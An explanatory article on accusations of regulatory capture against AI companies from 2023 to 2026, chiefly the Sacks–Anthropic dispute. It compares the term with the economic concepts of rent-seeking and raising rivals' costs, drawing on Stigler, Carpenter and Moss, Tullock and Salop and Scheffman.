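# "Regulatory capture" in the AI debate, and how it differs from rent-seeking and raising rivals' costs

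## How AI companies came to be accused of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is a term from economics and political science. In the narrow sense, it means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Some writers use it more broadly, for any state intervention skewed towards special interests. Since 2023 it has been a common charge against AI companies that ask governments for safety rules. Most people who make the charge believe the companies want rules that their smaller competitors could not afford to follow.

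Three other terms come up in the dispute. Frontier labs are the companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable AI models. An incumbent is a firm already established in a market, rather than one trying to enter or grow. A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a rule applies, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs, single steps of arithmetic), so companies that train only small models are exempt.

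### The 2023 Senate hearing

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that governments would have to limit the dangers of increasingly capable AI, as O'Brien reported in *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate 'increasingly powerful' A.I. systems* (2023). Altman proposed an agency that would license such systems and could revoke the licence of a company that broke safety standards. An IBM executive asked for regulation at the same hearing, and Microsoft and Google soon also backed regulation.

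Three weeks later, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in technology start-ups, attacked this kind of proposal in an essay, *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023). In a passage that buchman.co.il reproduces, he wrote that big AI companies should be free to build as fast as they can but "not allowed to achieve regulatory capture" or to form a cartel under government protection. One section was about "The Baptists and Bootleggers of AI", a comparison he explained on a podcast that Fortune (2023) covered that July. He said Prohibition was supported by Baptists, who sincerely thought alcohol was ruining American morals, and by bootleggers, who stood to get rich by selling it illegally. Andreessen was therefore objecting to companies asking the state for shelter from competition. His comparison did not involve winning over a regulator, and Altman's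 agency had no regulators to win over because it was still only a suggestion to some senators.

Bruce Yandle, the economist who had devised the theory of bootleggers and Baptists decades earlier, applied it to Altman in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*. The theory holds that regulation lasts when at least two groups want it for different reasons, one moral and the other financial. Yandle wrote that Altman's plea for regulation might be altruistic ("who can know?"), but that a sheltered market could also give OpenAI a head start while it helped set the standards for everyone else. He called this crony capitalism and never used the word "capture", but he came closer to describing capture than Andreessen had. He worried that regulatory "sandboxes", in which companies try out new products alongside their regulators, could let rivals learn each other's plans while officials looked on.

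Samuel Crombie and Jack Nicastro used the term "regulatory capture" in an article for Econlib. They argued that OpenAI could keep its profit margins through costly innovation, or it could "reduce the number of firms entering the market by government fiat". They saw the licensing proposal as a set of barriers to entry and wrote that "regulatory capture makes it virtually impossible" to enter a market that the cost of computing already makes difficult. They were using "capture" as a name for the barrier. They also cited private meetings with senators, a dinner with House members and a friendly reception at the hearing, but these involved legislators rather than regulators. They said OpenAI was seeking rents, meaning income above what a firm would earn under open competition.

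In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry", in a post that DailyAI reproduced. Read literally, the phrase means that the industry is captured, rather than a regulator. LeCun was describing lobbying, which he feared would lead to rules that killed off open-source AI, the models that anyone may download and modify. A few companies would then control what everyone reads and sees. He also blamed the calls for regulation on a "superiority complex" among companies that trust only themselves to build AI safely, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*. Meta was releasing its own models openly, so it had a commercial stake in the argument, as Andreessen's firm did.

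Altman accepted his critics' meaning of the phrase but denied that it applied. "Regulatory capture is bad, and we shouldn't mess with models below the threshold," he said in a clarification quoted by DP Tribune, adding that open-source models and small start-ups were obviously important. Hedger, a critic, replied in the same article that even if Altman's motives were "purely noble", companies of IBM's size could comply with a licensing regime and would take advantage of it.

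### Sacks against Anthropic, October 2025

In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance suggested at a summit in Paris that AI companies asking for regulation might simply want to crush their future competitors, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts. Later that year, Amodei wrote a newspaper essay against a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* accused him of petitioning the government to put roadblocks in his rivals' way.

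The accusation people now quote most came on 14 October 2025, when David Sacks, a venture capitalist then serving as the White House's "AI czar", wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). Sacks was responding to Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, who had just shared an essay about being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, 2025).

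Sacks alleged that Anthropic was frightening people about AI and that this had produced a wave of state laws that hurt start-ups. The likely background was California's SB 53, a transparency law that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed about two weeks before. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Supporting a bill is a way to influence a legislature, and Sacks identified no agency that had started doing what Anthropic wanted. Sacks was himself the federal government's AI adviser, and he was publicly attacking the company.

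The claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible" also has little factual support. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* found little evidence that the company had single-handedly caused states to adopt AI protections. Anthropic had spent $910,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, nearly three times as much as in the previous quarter, but OpenAI had spent more over the previous year than Anthropic had so far in 2025. Gizmodo then directed the charge at Sacks, who held public office while Craft Ventures, the venture firm he co-founded, invested in a start-up that builds AI tools for federal contractors. Sacks and the firm say they sold large parts of their AI and crypto holdings, and the investment does not prove that he improperly influenced any policy. Still, an official with ties to the industry he advises on is closer to the narrow meaning of capture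 than a company endorsing a bill.

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic and the administration were "extremely lined up" in many areas. He said the company had backed SB 53 only because Congress had failed to act, and that it would prefer one federal standard. He treated the accusation as one about small companies and did not challenge the word "capture". On X he wrote that working with start-ups had changed Anthropic's views on regulation, and that simple rules with thresholds to protect them could benefit "the entire ecosystem".

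Amodei then issued his own statement, and Nolan reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (2025) that Hoffman, LinkedIn's co-founder, had also defended the company. Amodei pointed to Anthropic's cooperation with the federal government, including a $200 million agreement with the Department of Defense, according to a summary in AllMind's *Anthropic CEO claps back after Trump officials accuse firm of AI fear-mongering*. This cooperation is some evidence of goodwill towards the administration, but it doesn't bear on whether a given law favours big companies.

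In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025), Albergotti took Sacks's main claim to be that talk of AI safety is just a commercial tactic. Albergotti disagreed, judging that Clark and Amodei were sincere. But their sincerity settles less of the dispute than both sides seem to assume. Yandle's theory allows for sincere Baptists, and Hedger objected to licensing while assuming that Altman meant every word.

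### The charge in 2026

Sacks explained on the *All-In* podcast in March 2026 that by Anthropic's "regulatory capture strategy" he had meant its wish for "a permissioning regime in Washington for chips and models" (transcribed in MRC Free Speech America, 2026). Companies would need Washington's permission to release a new model or to sell AI chips anywhere in the world. He also allowed that Anthropic might want this for ideological reasons rather than to freeze out competitors. That is a large concession, because a company that lobbies out of conviction for a heavy-handed agency may be mistaken, but it has not captured the agency and is not obviously after extra profit.

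In July the argument moved to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Sacks and other critics said that greater scrutiny of these models could amount to regulatory capture, which Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described as safety rules that entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), published the same month, explained the term in nearly the same way. In this usage, a rule counts as capture if big companies end up better off, whether or not anyone intended it.

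Sacks repeated the charge in August, again on *All-In*. According to Kahn's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (2026), Sacks meant that Anthropic plays on fear of AI to persuade the government to pass strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet, eliminating competition from start-ups and open-source models. In this account, the government is frightened and misled rather than controlled by the company.

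Amodei replied on X that people in Silicon Valley tend to see all regulation as ending in capture, while people elsewhere see it as a check on corporate power, and that both views are too simple. In the text preserved by The Code, he wrote that his company takes great care to propose rules that "disadvantage (slow down)" the frontier labs and give smaller competitors an advantage. He cited exemptions for companies below a certain revenue or training cost. If the exemptions work as he described, they directly counter the charge of raising rivals' costs. However, they would not prevent capture in the narrow sense, because an agency could exempt every start-up and still do whatever the frontier labs wanted.

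Sacks answered that any regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers. He said it would create long queues for testing and approval and handicap the United States against China. This is a complaint that the regulator would be slow and burdensome, not that it would be captured, since a captured regulator would presumably approve Anthropic's models quickly.

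The accusation closest to the narrow meaning of regulatory capture came in September. On the 12th, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on frontier labs in democratic countries to slow down together. He said that some of this coordination would need an exemption from antitrust law, and that Anthropic would host independent evaluators permanently in its offices, as Kahn reported in *Push for AI regulation mounts* (2026). His preferred partner was METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Sacks responded that the labs didn't need Washington's permission to slow down, as Bolt put it in a headline for *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). He told them to stop pretending that they had to suspend antitrust law to "form a cartel" and that METR was independent when it was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". If they insisted on a regulatory framework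 of their own, he said, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

The remark about METR is a new kind of allegation because it concerns the overseer's independence. Erick Erickson developed it in a Patriot Post column, *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), which opens by strictly defining capture as a company gaining control of the officials who enforce a law it can't get rid of. The column's first example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, fits this definition. The board regulated American airlines and never approved a new trunk carrier in 40 years. In the second example, health insurers helped shape the Affordable Care Act and gained a mandate that Americans buy their product. This doesn't fit the definition, because the insurers got the mandate from Congress.

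Erickson then predicted that a future AI agency would take its experts from non-profits with the same donors as Anthropic, and that METR would be its evaluator. This would be capture if it happened, but the agency does not exist and METR is not a government body. Erickson also disclosed that Anthropic's model, Claude, had written nearly all of the column, which is a good reason to check its claims about funding before relying on them.

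Some supporters of regulation are also uneasy about the companies' role. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (2026), Noah called President Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but also warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. His magazine, *The New Republic*, ran the column under the label "Regulatory Capture".

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, asking Congress for mandatory risk assessments and outside audits, among other measures. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture" once more. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," he wrote in a post that VandeHei and Allen quoted in *AI leaders beg* (2026), and he said that such rules could not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. This is the plainest statement of his view so far, and it is entirely about compliance costs. VandeHei and Allen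 also observed that there had been no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay.

### The objection to the word

Most of these speakers are arguably using the wrong term. Regulatory capture, in the narrow sense, is a regulator coming to serve the industry it oversees, so it can't happen without a regulator. Rent-seeking is spending effort or money to obtain rents through government privilege instead of producing something of value. Raising rivals' costs is gaining profit by making competitors' costs rise by more than one's own, by private means or through regulation. Andreessen, LeCun and (apart from the remark about METR) Sacks described companies asking lawmakers for burdens that would fall more heavily on their competitors, which fits "rent-seeking" or "raising rivals' costs" better than "capture". This objection works only if the narrow sense is the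 right one, and it doesn't refute the accusation itself, since a company can do real harm either way. Writers who know all three terms don't always distinguish them. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, defines capture in an essay on AI as industry steering regulation to its own advantage, then treats rent-seeking and raising rivals' costs as part of the same process. The essay cites the economist George Stigler and presents his account as one in which capture can begin with lobbying legislators.

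## What regulatory capture means, and whether the common usage is wrong

### Agencies that side with their industry

The narrow sense of "capture" is the older one, developed by political scientists in the 1950s. Samuel Huntington published an article on the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the federal railroad regulator, in 1952, and Marver Bernstein's book on regulatory commissions followed in 1955. As Posner (1974) summarized this school's view in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, a legislature sets up an agency to restrain an industry, and over the years the industry comes to dominate the agency and defeats its original purpose.

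Huntington and Bernstein both drew on an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president against trying to get rid of the ICC. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's wish for supervision and that, as it aged, it would be more and more inclined to "take the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have often quoted the letter as evidence that the railroads captured the ICC. But Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that the letter records only what one interested observer expected to happen.

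A more recent example of an agency accused of capture in the narrow sense is the US Minerals Management Service (MMS), which oversaw offshore drilling at the time of the Deepwater Horizon explosion and oil spill in 2010. After the spill, newspapers reported that MMS staff had fraternised with the industry and deferred to it on rig safety. One columnist, whom Carpenter and Moss quote, called the agency "a rubber stamp for BP".

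Even this case is less clear than it looks. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to the same book, Moss and Carpenter report Christopher Carrigan's finding that some of the pressure on the MMS came from voters and elected legislators, who had given it potentially incompatible aims. An agency can therefore favour an industry because voters and legislators want it to.

### Regulation as something an industry acquires

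The economist George Stigler instead argued, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), that industries as a rule acquire their regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. In his account, the agency need not have started out impartial and then been corrupted, because the industry may have wanted it from the start. He saw the political party in power as supplying regulation in return for the industry's votes and resources, such as campaign contributions.

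The industry wants to use the state's power to coerce, and Stigler listed four uses for it: subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, price fixing, and measures that affect substitutes and complements. Butter producers, he wrote, would like to suppress margarine and encourage the production of bread. He thought industries usually preferred control over entry to cash, because cash would attract new firms that would take a share of it. American oil import quotas cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, although refiners would have found $2.5 billion in cash equally attractive. Stigler hypothesized that every industry or occupation with enough political power to use the state "will seek to control entry".

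He did not think the biggest firms would get everything they wanted, because small firms have more influence in politics than in an open market. Under the original oil quotas, the smallest refiners received import rights equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily oil use, and the largest only 3.8 per cent.

Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states had set for trucks by the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from the railroads. He expected strict limits where the railroads had most to lose. Trucks competed best over short distances, so a long average railroad haul meant that a state's railroads had less to fear. He also allowed for the number of trucks on farms, since farmers wanted heavy trucks, and for the quality of the roads, since good roads could bear them. His equation was:

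weight limit = a + b × (farm trucks per 1,000 agricultural workers) + c × (average railroad haul) + d × (percentage of roads with a high-quality surface)

All three coefficients were positive, as he had predicted. An extra 100 miles of average haul was associated with a weight limit about 2,900 pounds higher for four-wheel trucks and 7,900 pounds higher for six-wheel trucks.

The evidence is weaker than this suggests. Stigler wrote that all three variables were statistically significant, but for six-wheel trucks the t-value for road quality (the estimate divided by its standard error) was only 1.15, and researchers usually look for about 2. More seriously, a legislature that cared only about safety could have produced the same pattern. Carrigan and Coglianese explain in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that long hauls may simply indicate a thinly populated state, where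 heavy trucks endanger fewer people.

Stigler had better evidence from Texas and Louisiana. Both states allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on trucks that served a single railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more stations and so competed with the railroad. It is hard to think of a safety reason for the difference. The railroads gained from a burden on another industry, so Stigler's best-known example of acquired regulation is also an example of raising rivals' costs.

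Carrigan and Coglianese note that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, although serious writing on capture nearly always cites it. In 1974, Posner applied the word "capture" to the whole family of theories in which regulation serves interest groups, while calling it "a poor term but one that will do for now". He thought it described the political scientists' version "particularly well", and he credited Stigler with replacing a militaristic metaphor with the neutral language of supply and demand. Posner's comments give some support to people who would reserve the word for agencies, but they also show that the wider usage is at least half a century old.

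### Testing the correction

The common usage faces three objections that need separate answers: that capture requires a regulator, that seeking barriers to entry is different from capture, and that asking for a rule is different from obtaining it.

Whether capture requires a regulator depends on what counts as regulation. Dal Bó's review of the research, *Regulatory Capture* (2006), is usually cited for the broad view. *Regulation and Regulatory Capture* explains that, on this view, economic regulation includes every form of state intervention in the economy, but adds that a more specific definition is more common. If a statute or a tariff counts as regulation, a special interest can capture it without influencing an agency.

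In practice, much of the scholarship applies "capture" to legislatures as well as agencies. Carpenter and Moss observe that Stigler's truck limits and licensing laws came mostly from legislatures, and their own definition covers regulation "in law or application". Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites Stigler in warning that Big Tech can capture both legislative and administrative processes. The Technology Liberation Front (2010), a technology policy blog, defines capture as special interests co-opting "policymakers or political bodies", with regulatory agencies as the main case.

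Carrigan and Coglianese criticise Stigler for hardly distinguishing legislators from bureaucrats, who work in different institutions and have different incentives. This is a reasonable objection to using "capture" so broadly, and a good reason to say which group one is accusing, but it doesn't show that the term applies only to agencies.

The claim about barriers to entry is the weakest of the three. Control of entry is central to Stigler's theory, and Carpenter and Moss say that "entry-barrier capture" was also the main worry of Huntington and Bernstein. An agency-based definition can also include entry barriers. The reference entry *Regulatory Capture* uses such a definition, and its example is taxi rules that mainly keep new competitors out.

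Writers on AI also use the term this way. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), describe a "classical model of capture" in which monopolists try to raise barriers to entry through over-regulation. They say most commentators on AI have this model in mind, with incumbents supporting strict rules, such as licensing requirements, to block new entrants. So Andreessen and Sacks were using the word in an established sense. The same lobbying can be both rent-seeking and an attempt at capture.

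The most defensible distinction is between asking for a rule and obtaining it, because capture refers to a result. Wei and colleagues define it as a policy outcome that is against the public interest and results from industry influence. Failed lobbying is therefore not capture, and neither is a bad policy that no company influenced.

Carpenter and Moss set a demanding test for capture, although their description of it as a "result or process" sounds looser. Anyone who alleges capture should first say what the public interest is, in terms that could turn out to be wrong. They should then show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry acted deliberately and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of that shift.

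Most of the accusations against AI companies fail this test because there has been so little policy for the companies to shift. Congress has not created the licensing agency that Altman proposed in 2023. California did enact SB 53, but a critic would still have to show that it serves Anthropic at the public's expense. Like Olney's letter, a forecast that some future agency will favour the frontier labs may prove right, but it isn't evidence that capture has happened. Wei and colleagues warn that accusations of capture can be premature and confusing while regulation is still being debated.

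Some critics allege only an attempt at capture. LeCun wrote that the companies were "attempting" a capture, and Sacks spoke of a "strategy" and a "bid". That accusation makes sense even if no capture has happened yet, but it needs evidence of intent, and Sacks himself allowed that Anthropic's reasons might be ideological.

A rule that benefits large companies is not necessarily a product of capture. In a 2021 ProMarket article, Carpenter described a mathematical model in which a neutral regulator approves products under uncertainty. The regulator has more data on older and larger firms, so it trusts them more, which gives them a lasting advantage that nobody designed. Carpenter and Moss also quote the economist Roger Noll's warning that all regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. The loose usage in the 2026 argument over open-weight models therefore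 leaves out an essential part of the term's meaning.

So the common usage is defensible as a description of what companies want, but wrong about what they have achieved. Carpenter doubts the word itself. He wrote that it has become "too sexy for its own (or our) good" and that critics often use it when they are merely disappointed with a policy. Li (2023), in *Regulatory capture’s third face of power*, similarly observes that people casually apply the term to any regulation that benefits industry over the public, while social scientists have struggled to define how capture comes about.

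### What researchers have found in AI policy

Researchers who study capture in AI policy worry less about barriers to entry than the public debate suggests. In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. None of the experts was then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose AI. Most did not believe that American AI policy was captured, though many were concerned about how much influence the industry had. Most feared that capture would produce weak rules or none.

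Only three interviewees talked about companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two doubted that it was happening. One said that AI developers weren't trying to build regulatory moats because they had yet to commercialise their products successfully, a reason specific to early 2024. The other thought the idea of regulatory barriers made no sense "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", presumably because the cost of training already keeps most firms out. The third, a former congressional staffer, came closer to Sacks's view, suggesting that large companies might want to turn their existing practices into law so that they would avoid new compliance costs while their competitors had to catch up.

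The sample is small and not random, and it reflects what well-placed people believed at the time. It is still a useful check on the assumption that a captured AI policy would be strict.

The experts also described how companies influence policy. Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions policymakers consider, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and direct advocacy in 13. Ten mentioned academic capture, in which industry money shapes research that policymakers rely on. Some also worried about private bodies that do a regulator's work, such as auditors and standards organisations. Wei and colleagues say companies can capture these in much the same way as government institutions. On that view, the complaint that METR is too close to Anthropic is a complaint about regulatory capture, whether or not it is true.

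Wei and colleagues also doubt the sincerity of some accusers. They note that companies and investors have made accusations of capture that seem to serve their own interests, and cite Andreessen and LeCun among the examples.

Carpenter and Moss call the outcome that most of the interviewees feared "corrosive capture", in which an industry gets rules weakened or feebly enforced, against the public interest. A possible example comes from finance, where two federal bank regulators exempted national banks and federal thrifts from state mortgage laws in the 1990s and early 2000s. Carpenter and Moss think that this kind of pressure is now considerably more common than efforts to expand regulation.

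An example from AI is Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral. Two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said he then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would exempt the company. If capture can include lobbying for exemptions, a company's opposition to regulation doesn't show that it isn't seeking capture. People who accuse Anthropic of capture for supporting rules would have to apply the same test to companies that lobby against rules.

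Posner drew a different conclusion from the same change, arguing in his chapter of the 2014 book that the term "capture" has lost its relevance because firms now mostly try to weaken regulation instead of seizing it to use against competitors. Moss and Carpenter agree about the change but prefer a definition broad enough to cover both strategies. Posner's argument nevertheless supports the AI critics' use of the term, since he took "capture" to mean seizing regulation to use against competitors.

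The largest study of capture in AI so far also uses the broadest definitions. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms, including lobbying, private meetings, the revolving door between government and industry, hype about AI's abilities, and disregard for existing laws, and looked for them in 100 news articles. They had collected 25 of the articles themselves, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits. They found 249 instances, and only 11 articles contained none. The most common justification in the articles was that regulation stifles innovation, which is an argument against rules.

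These figures describe news coverage of how companies behave. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Many of their mechanisms would not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's test. For instance, a company that ignores copyright law is breaking a rule, but it has not necessarily changed that rule in its favor.

The results depended a good deal on how the researchers chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles they had gathered themselves and in 3 per cent of the Reuters ones. The categories were also hard to apply. Two people labelled each article, and before discussing their answers they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled differences by discussion and left out mechanisms on which they could not agree. The study is more useful as a catalogue of tactics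 than as evidence that governments have given way to them.

### Why the word matters

A captured agency and a badly designed rule need different remedies. If a law imposes fixed costs that only large companies can afford, as Sacks complained in November 2026, the problem is the law itself. Legislators can add an exemption, lower the cost of compliance or repeal the law. Replacing the officials would achieve little, because even honest and independent officials would have to enforce the law.

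If the agency is the problem, redrafting the rule may not help, since the same officials will interpret the new version. Most of the remedies Moss and Carpenter collect concern who has access to an agency and what information it has. They include independent scientific expertise, formal representation for consumers, and review by courts. For AI, Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise inside government, non-industry funding for researchers, and stronger ethics rules for officials who leave to work for AI companies. Stigler would have expected little from appeals to officials' consciences. He wrote that criticising the ICC for favouring railroads was like criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries, and that the only way to get a different commission was to change its political support.

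People who allege capture often go on to recommend abolishing the regulation. Carpenter and Moss think this is justified only when capture is "strong", by which they mean that it leaves the public worse off than it would be without the rule. Moss and Carpenter put this in simple algebra. Let *B* be the benefits of a regulation, *K* its costs and *C* the loss due to capture. If any net benefit is enough to justify a rule, capture is strong when

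*B* − *K* − *C* < 0

and weak otherwise. Suppose that a safety rule brings benefits worth 10 and costs 6. If the industry's influence wastes 3, the rule is still worth having, and the sensible response is to reduce the influence. If it wastes 5, the public would be better off without the rule as it stands. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare.

When capture has weakened a regulator, abolishing regulation would give the industry what it wanted, so Carpenter and Moss suggest replacing the whole framework with a better one. The Department of the Interior did this with the MMS after the 2010 spill. But if Carrigan is right that legislators had given the agency conflicting aims, its replacement could have the same problem unless they also changed those aims.

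## Rent-seeking and raising rivals' costs

### Spending money to win a privilege

The idea of rent-seeking grew out of measurements, begun in the 1950s, which suggested that monopolies and tariffs did very little economic damage, although economists had long condemned them. Two estimates for the United States put the loss from monopoly at 0.07 and 0.01 per cent of gross national product, as Tullock (2003) recalled in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*. The estimates covered the purchases that people gave up because prices were too high. They left out the extra money the remaining customers paid, because it went to the monopolist and so stayed within society.

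Gordon Tullock had given his own explanation in 1967, in *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (reprinted in 2008). He argued that economists had overlooked what firms spend to get and keep a monopoly, especially when they seek government protection. If a firm would earn an extra $100 without its competitors and can get rid of them for $99, it will do so. Its accounts will show a gain of only $1, even though it spent $99 on something of no use to any customer. Tullock compared this with theft, which transfers wealth but also leads thieves to spend money on crowbars and everyone else to spend money on locks. Three journals rejected the article before a fourth accepted it. George Stigler signed one of the rejection letters, which said the ideas were already well known.

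The term "rent-seeking", which Tullock did not use, came into use after 1974, when Krueger's *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* examined how firms compete for import licences. If a government limits imports, a licence is worth money because its holder can buy goods at the world price and sell them at the higher domestic price. Where officials give out licences in proportion to factory size, a firm may build unneeded capacity to qualify for more. Where officials decide case by case, firms may move to the capital, hire officials' relatives or pay bribes.

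Krueger estimated that rents came to 7.3 per cent of national income in India in 1964, and that import licences alone were worth about 15 per cent of Turkey's gross national product in 1968. These are rough estimates of the rents themselves, and the amount wasted depends on how hard firms compete for them. In her theoretical model, a tariff and a quota can cut imports by the same amount, but if people compete for licences under the quota, society also loses the work they put into competing.

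Much of this activity is legal. Krueger thought that most people who do it don't see themselves as rent-seekers, so someone can be sincere and still be rent-seeking.

### A dominant firm and its small competitors

A firm can obtain a rent without harming a competitor, for instance through a subsidy to its whole industry. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) covers the narrower case of a firm that profits because its competitors' costs go up. The paper is about antitrust law, and many of its examples don't involve government. In one, an industry-wide wage agreement in coal hurt small companies most because they relied more on labour, while the dominant companies relied more on machinery.

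Their model has one dominant firm and a "fringe" of competitors, each too small to influence the price. Each fringe firm produces until one more unit would cost more than it sells for. The dominant firm serves the remaining customers and sets the price that earns it the most. If something raises the fringe's costs, the small firms produce less at any given price. That leaves more customers for the dominant firm, which can sell more, charge more, or both.

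Salop and Scheffman thought raising rivals' costs was a better strategy than predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive out its competitors and hopes to recover the money later. A large firm that cuts its price loses money faster than its rivals because it sells more. It recovers its losses only if they leave the market, so they may doubt that it will keep its price low. A firm that raises its rivals' costs can profit immediately, even if they all stay in business. It doesn't need large cash reserves, and it can often make the change hard to reverse, which makes the threat more believable.

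A mandatory product standard may even be, in Salop and Scheffman's words, "virtually costless to the predator". A company that already makes its product to the standard doesn't have to change anything when a law requires everyone to do so. *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1986) lists lobbying legislatures and agencies as a way to raise rivals' costs, alongside exclusive contracts and advertising wars.

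A law can impose costs on some firms and not on their rivals. In 1886 the US Congress taxed margarine at two cents a pound and charged each manufacturer $600 a year, each wholesaler $480 and each retailer $48. Butter makers paid none of these charges. In a history of food and drug regulation, the economist Marc Law attributes the restrictions on margarine to dairy interests.

### When a rule pays

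Higher costs for competitors do not in themselves make a firm any richer. Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, worked out what else has to happen. They combined research on rent-seeking, which was about firms using the government to block entry, with research on raising rivals' costs, which was mostly about private tactics. They argued that the same conditions for success apply in both cases. A rule that raises costs is profitable for a firm only if

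rise in market price > rise in the firm's own average cost

Average cost is total cost divided by the number of units sold. A firm's profit is the gap between price and average cost, multiplied by the number of units it sells. If that number stays the same, profit can grow only if the gap widens. The firm may then be able to increase its profit further by changing how much it sells.

The size of the price rise depends largely on the customers. Demand is elastic when a small increase in price makes people buy much less, usually because they have good alternatives. Salop and Scheffman's 1983 condition implies that, if the dominant firm keeps its output fixed,

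price rise = *m* ÷ [1 + *e* / ((1 − *s*) × *f*)]

Here *m* is the increase in the fringe's marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit), *e* is the elasticity of demand, *s* is the dominant firm's market share, and *f* is the fringe's elasticity of supply (how strongly its output responds to price).

Suppose the fringe's marginal cost rises by 2.00, the dominant firm has half the market, and *f* is 2. If customers buy the same amount whatever the price (*e* = 0), the price rises by the full 2.00. If *e* is 1, it rises by 1.00, and if *e* is 9, by only 0.20. With perfectly elastic demand, any increase would send every customer elsewhere, so the price doesn't rise and the strategy fails.

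The price rise also depends on market share. If *e* is 1 but the dominant firm already has 90 per cent of the market, the price rises by only 0.33, because the fringe is so small that reducing its output hardly affects the total supply. A firm in that position has more to gain from keeping out new competitors than from burdening the few it has.

Newcomers also matter because many compliance costs are fixed. An audit may cost the same however much a company sells, so it doesn't change the cost of making one more unit. An established competitor may therefore have no reason to raise its price. But a company deciding whether to enter a market has to expect to cover all its costs, including the audit, so Salop and colleagues treat an entrant's average cost as its marginal cost. If the audit keeps newcomers out, prices can rise until entering becomes worthwhile again.

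They also called keeping out new entrants a "better buy" than holding back existing firms. A company that has already paid for its factory has a lot to lose from a new rule and will spend heavily to stop it, while one that hasn't built anything yet has less at stake. This helps explain why Stigler expected industries to seek control over entry.

A simple example shows how the condition works. Suppose a rule costs every firm 100 a year. An incumbent sells 1,000 units, so its average cost rises by 0.10. Its small rivals sell 50 units each, so theirs rise by 2.00. This is the kind of burden Sacks had in mind when he complained of fixed costs that big labs can absorb. If the incumbent goes on selling 1,000 units, its profit changes as follows:

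| Situation | Price rise | Extra revenue | Compliance cost | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The price rises enough to cover the small rivals' extra cost | 2.00 | 2,000 | 100 | +1,900 |
| Customers' alternatives hold the price down | 0.05 | 50 | 100 | −50 |
| Small rivals are exempt and the price stays put | 0.00 | 0 | 100 | −100 |

The incumbent breaks even if the price rises by 0.10. When customers have good alternatives, it loses money even though the rule costs its rivals twenty times as much per unit. Critics who show that a rule burdens small firms more than large ones therefore also need a reason to expect prices to rise.

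The example may understate the incumbent's gain because it assumes that the incumbent's sales stay the same. Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, point out that compliance costs usually don't depend on output, and that a firm can profit from raising everyone's fixed costs if this drives a competitor out. It may profit even if its own costs rise at least as much as its rivals'.

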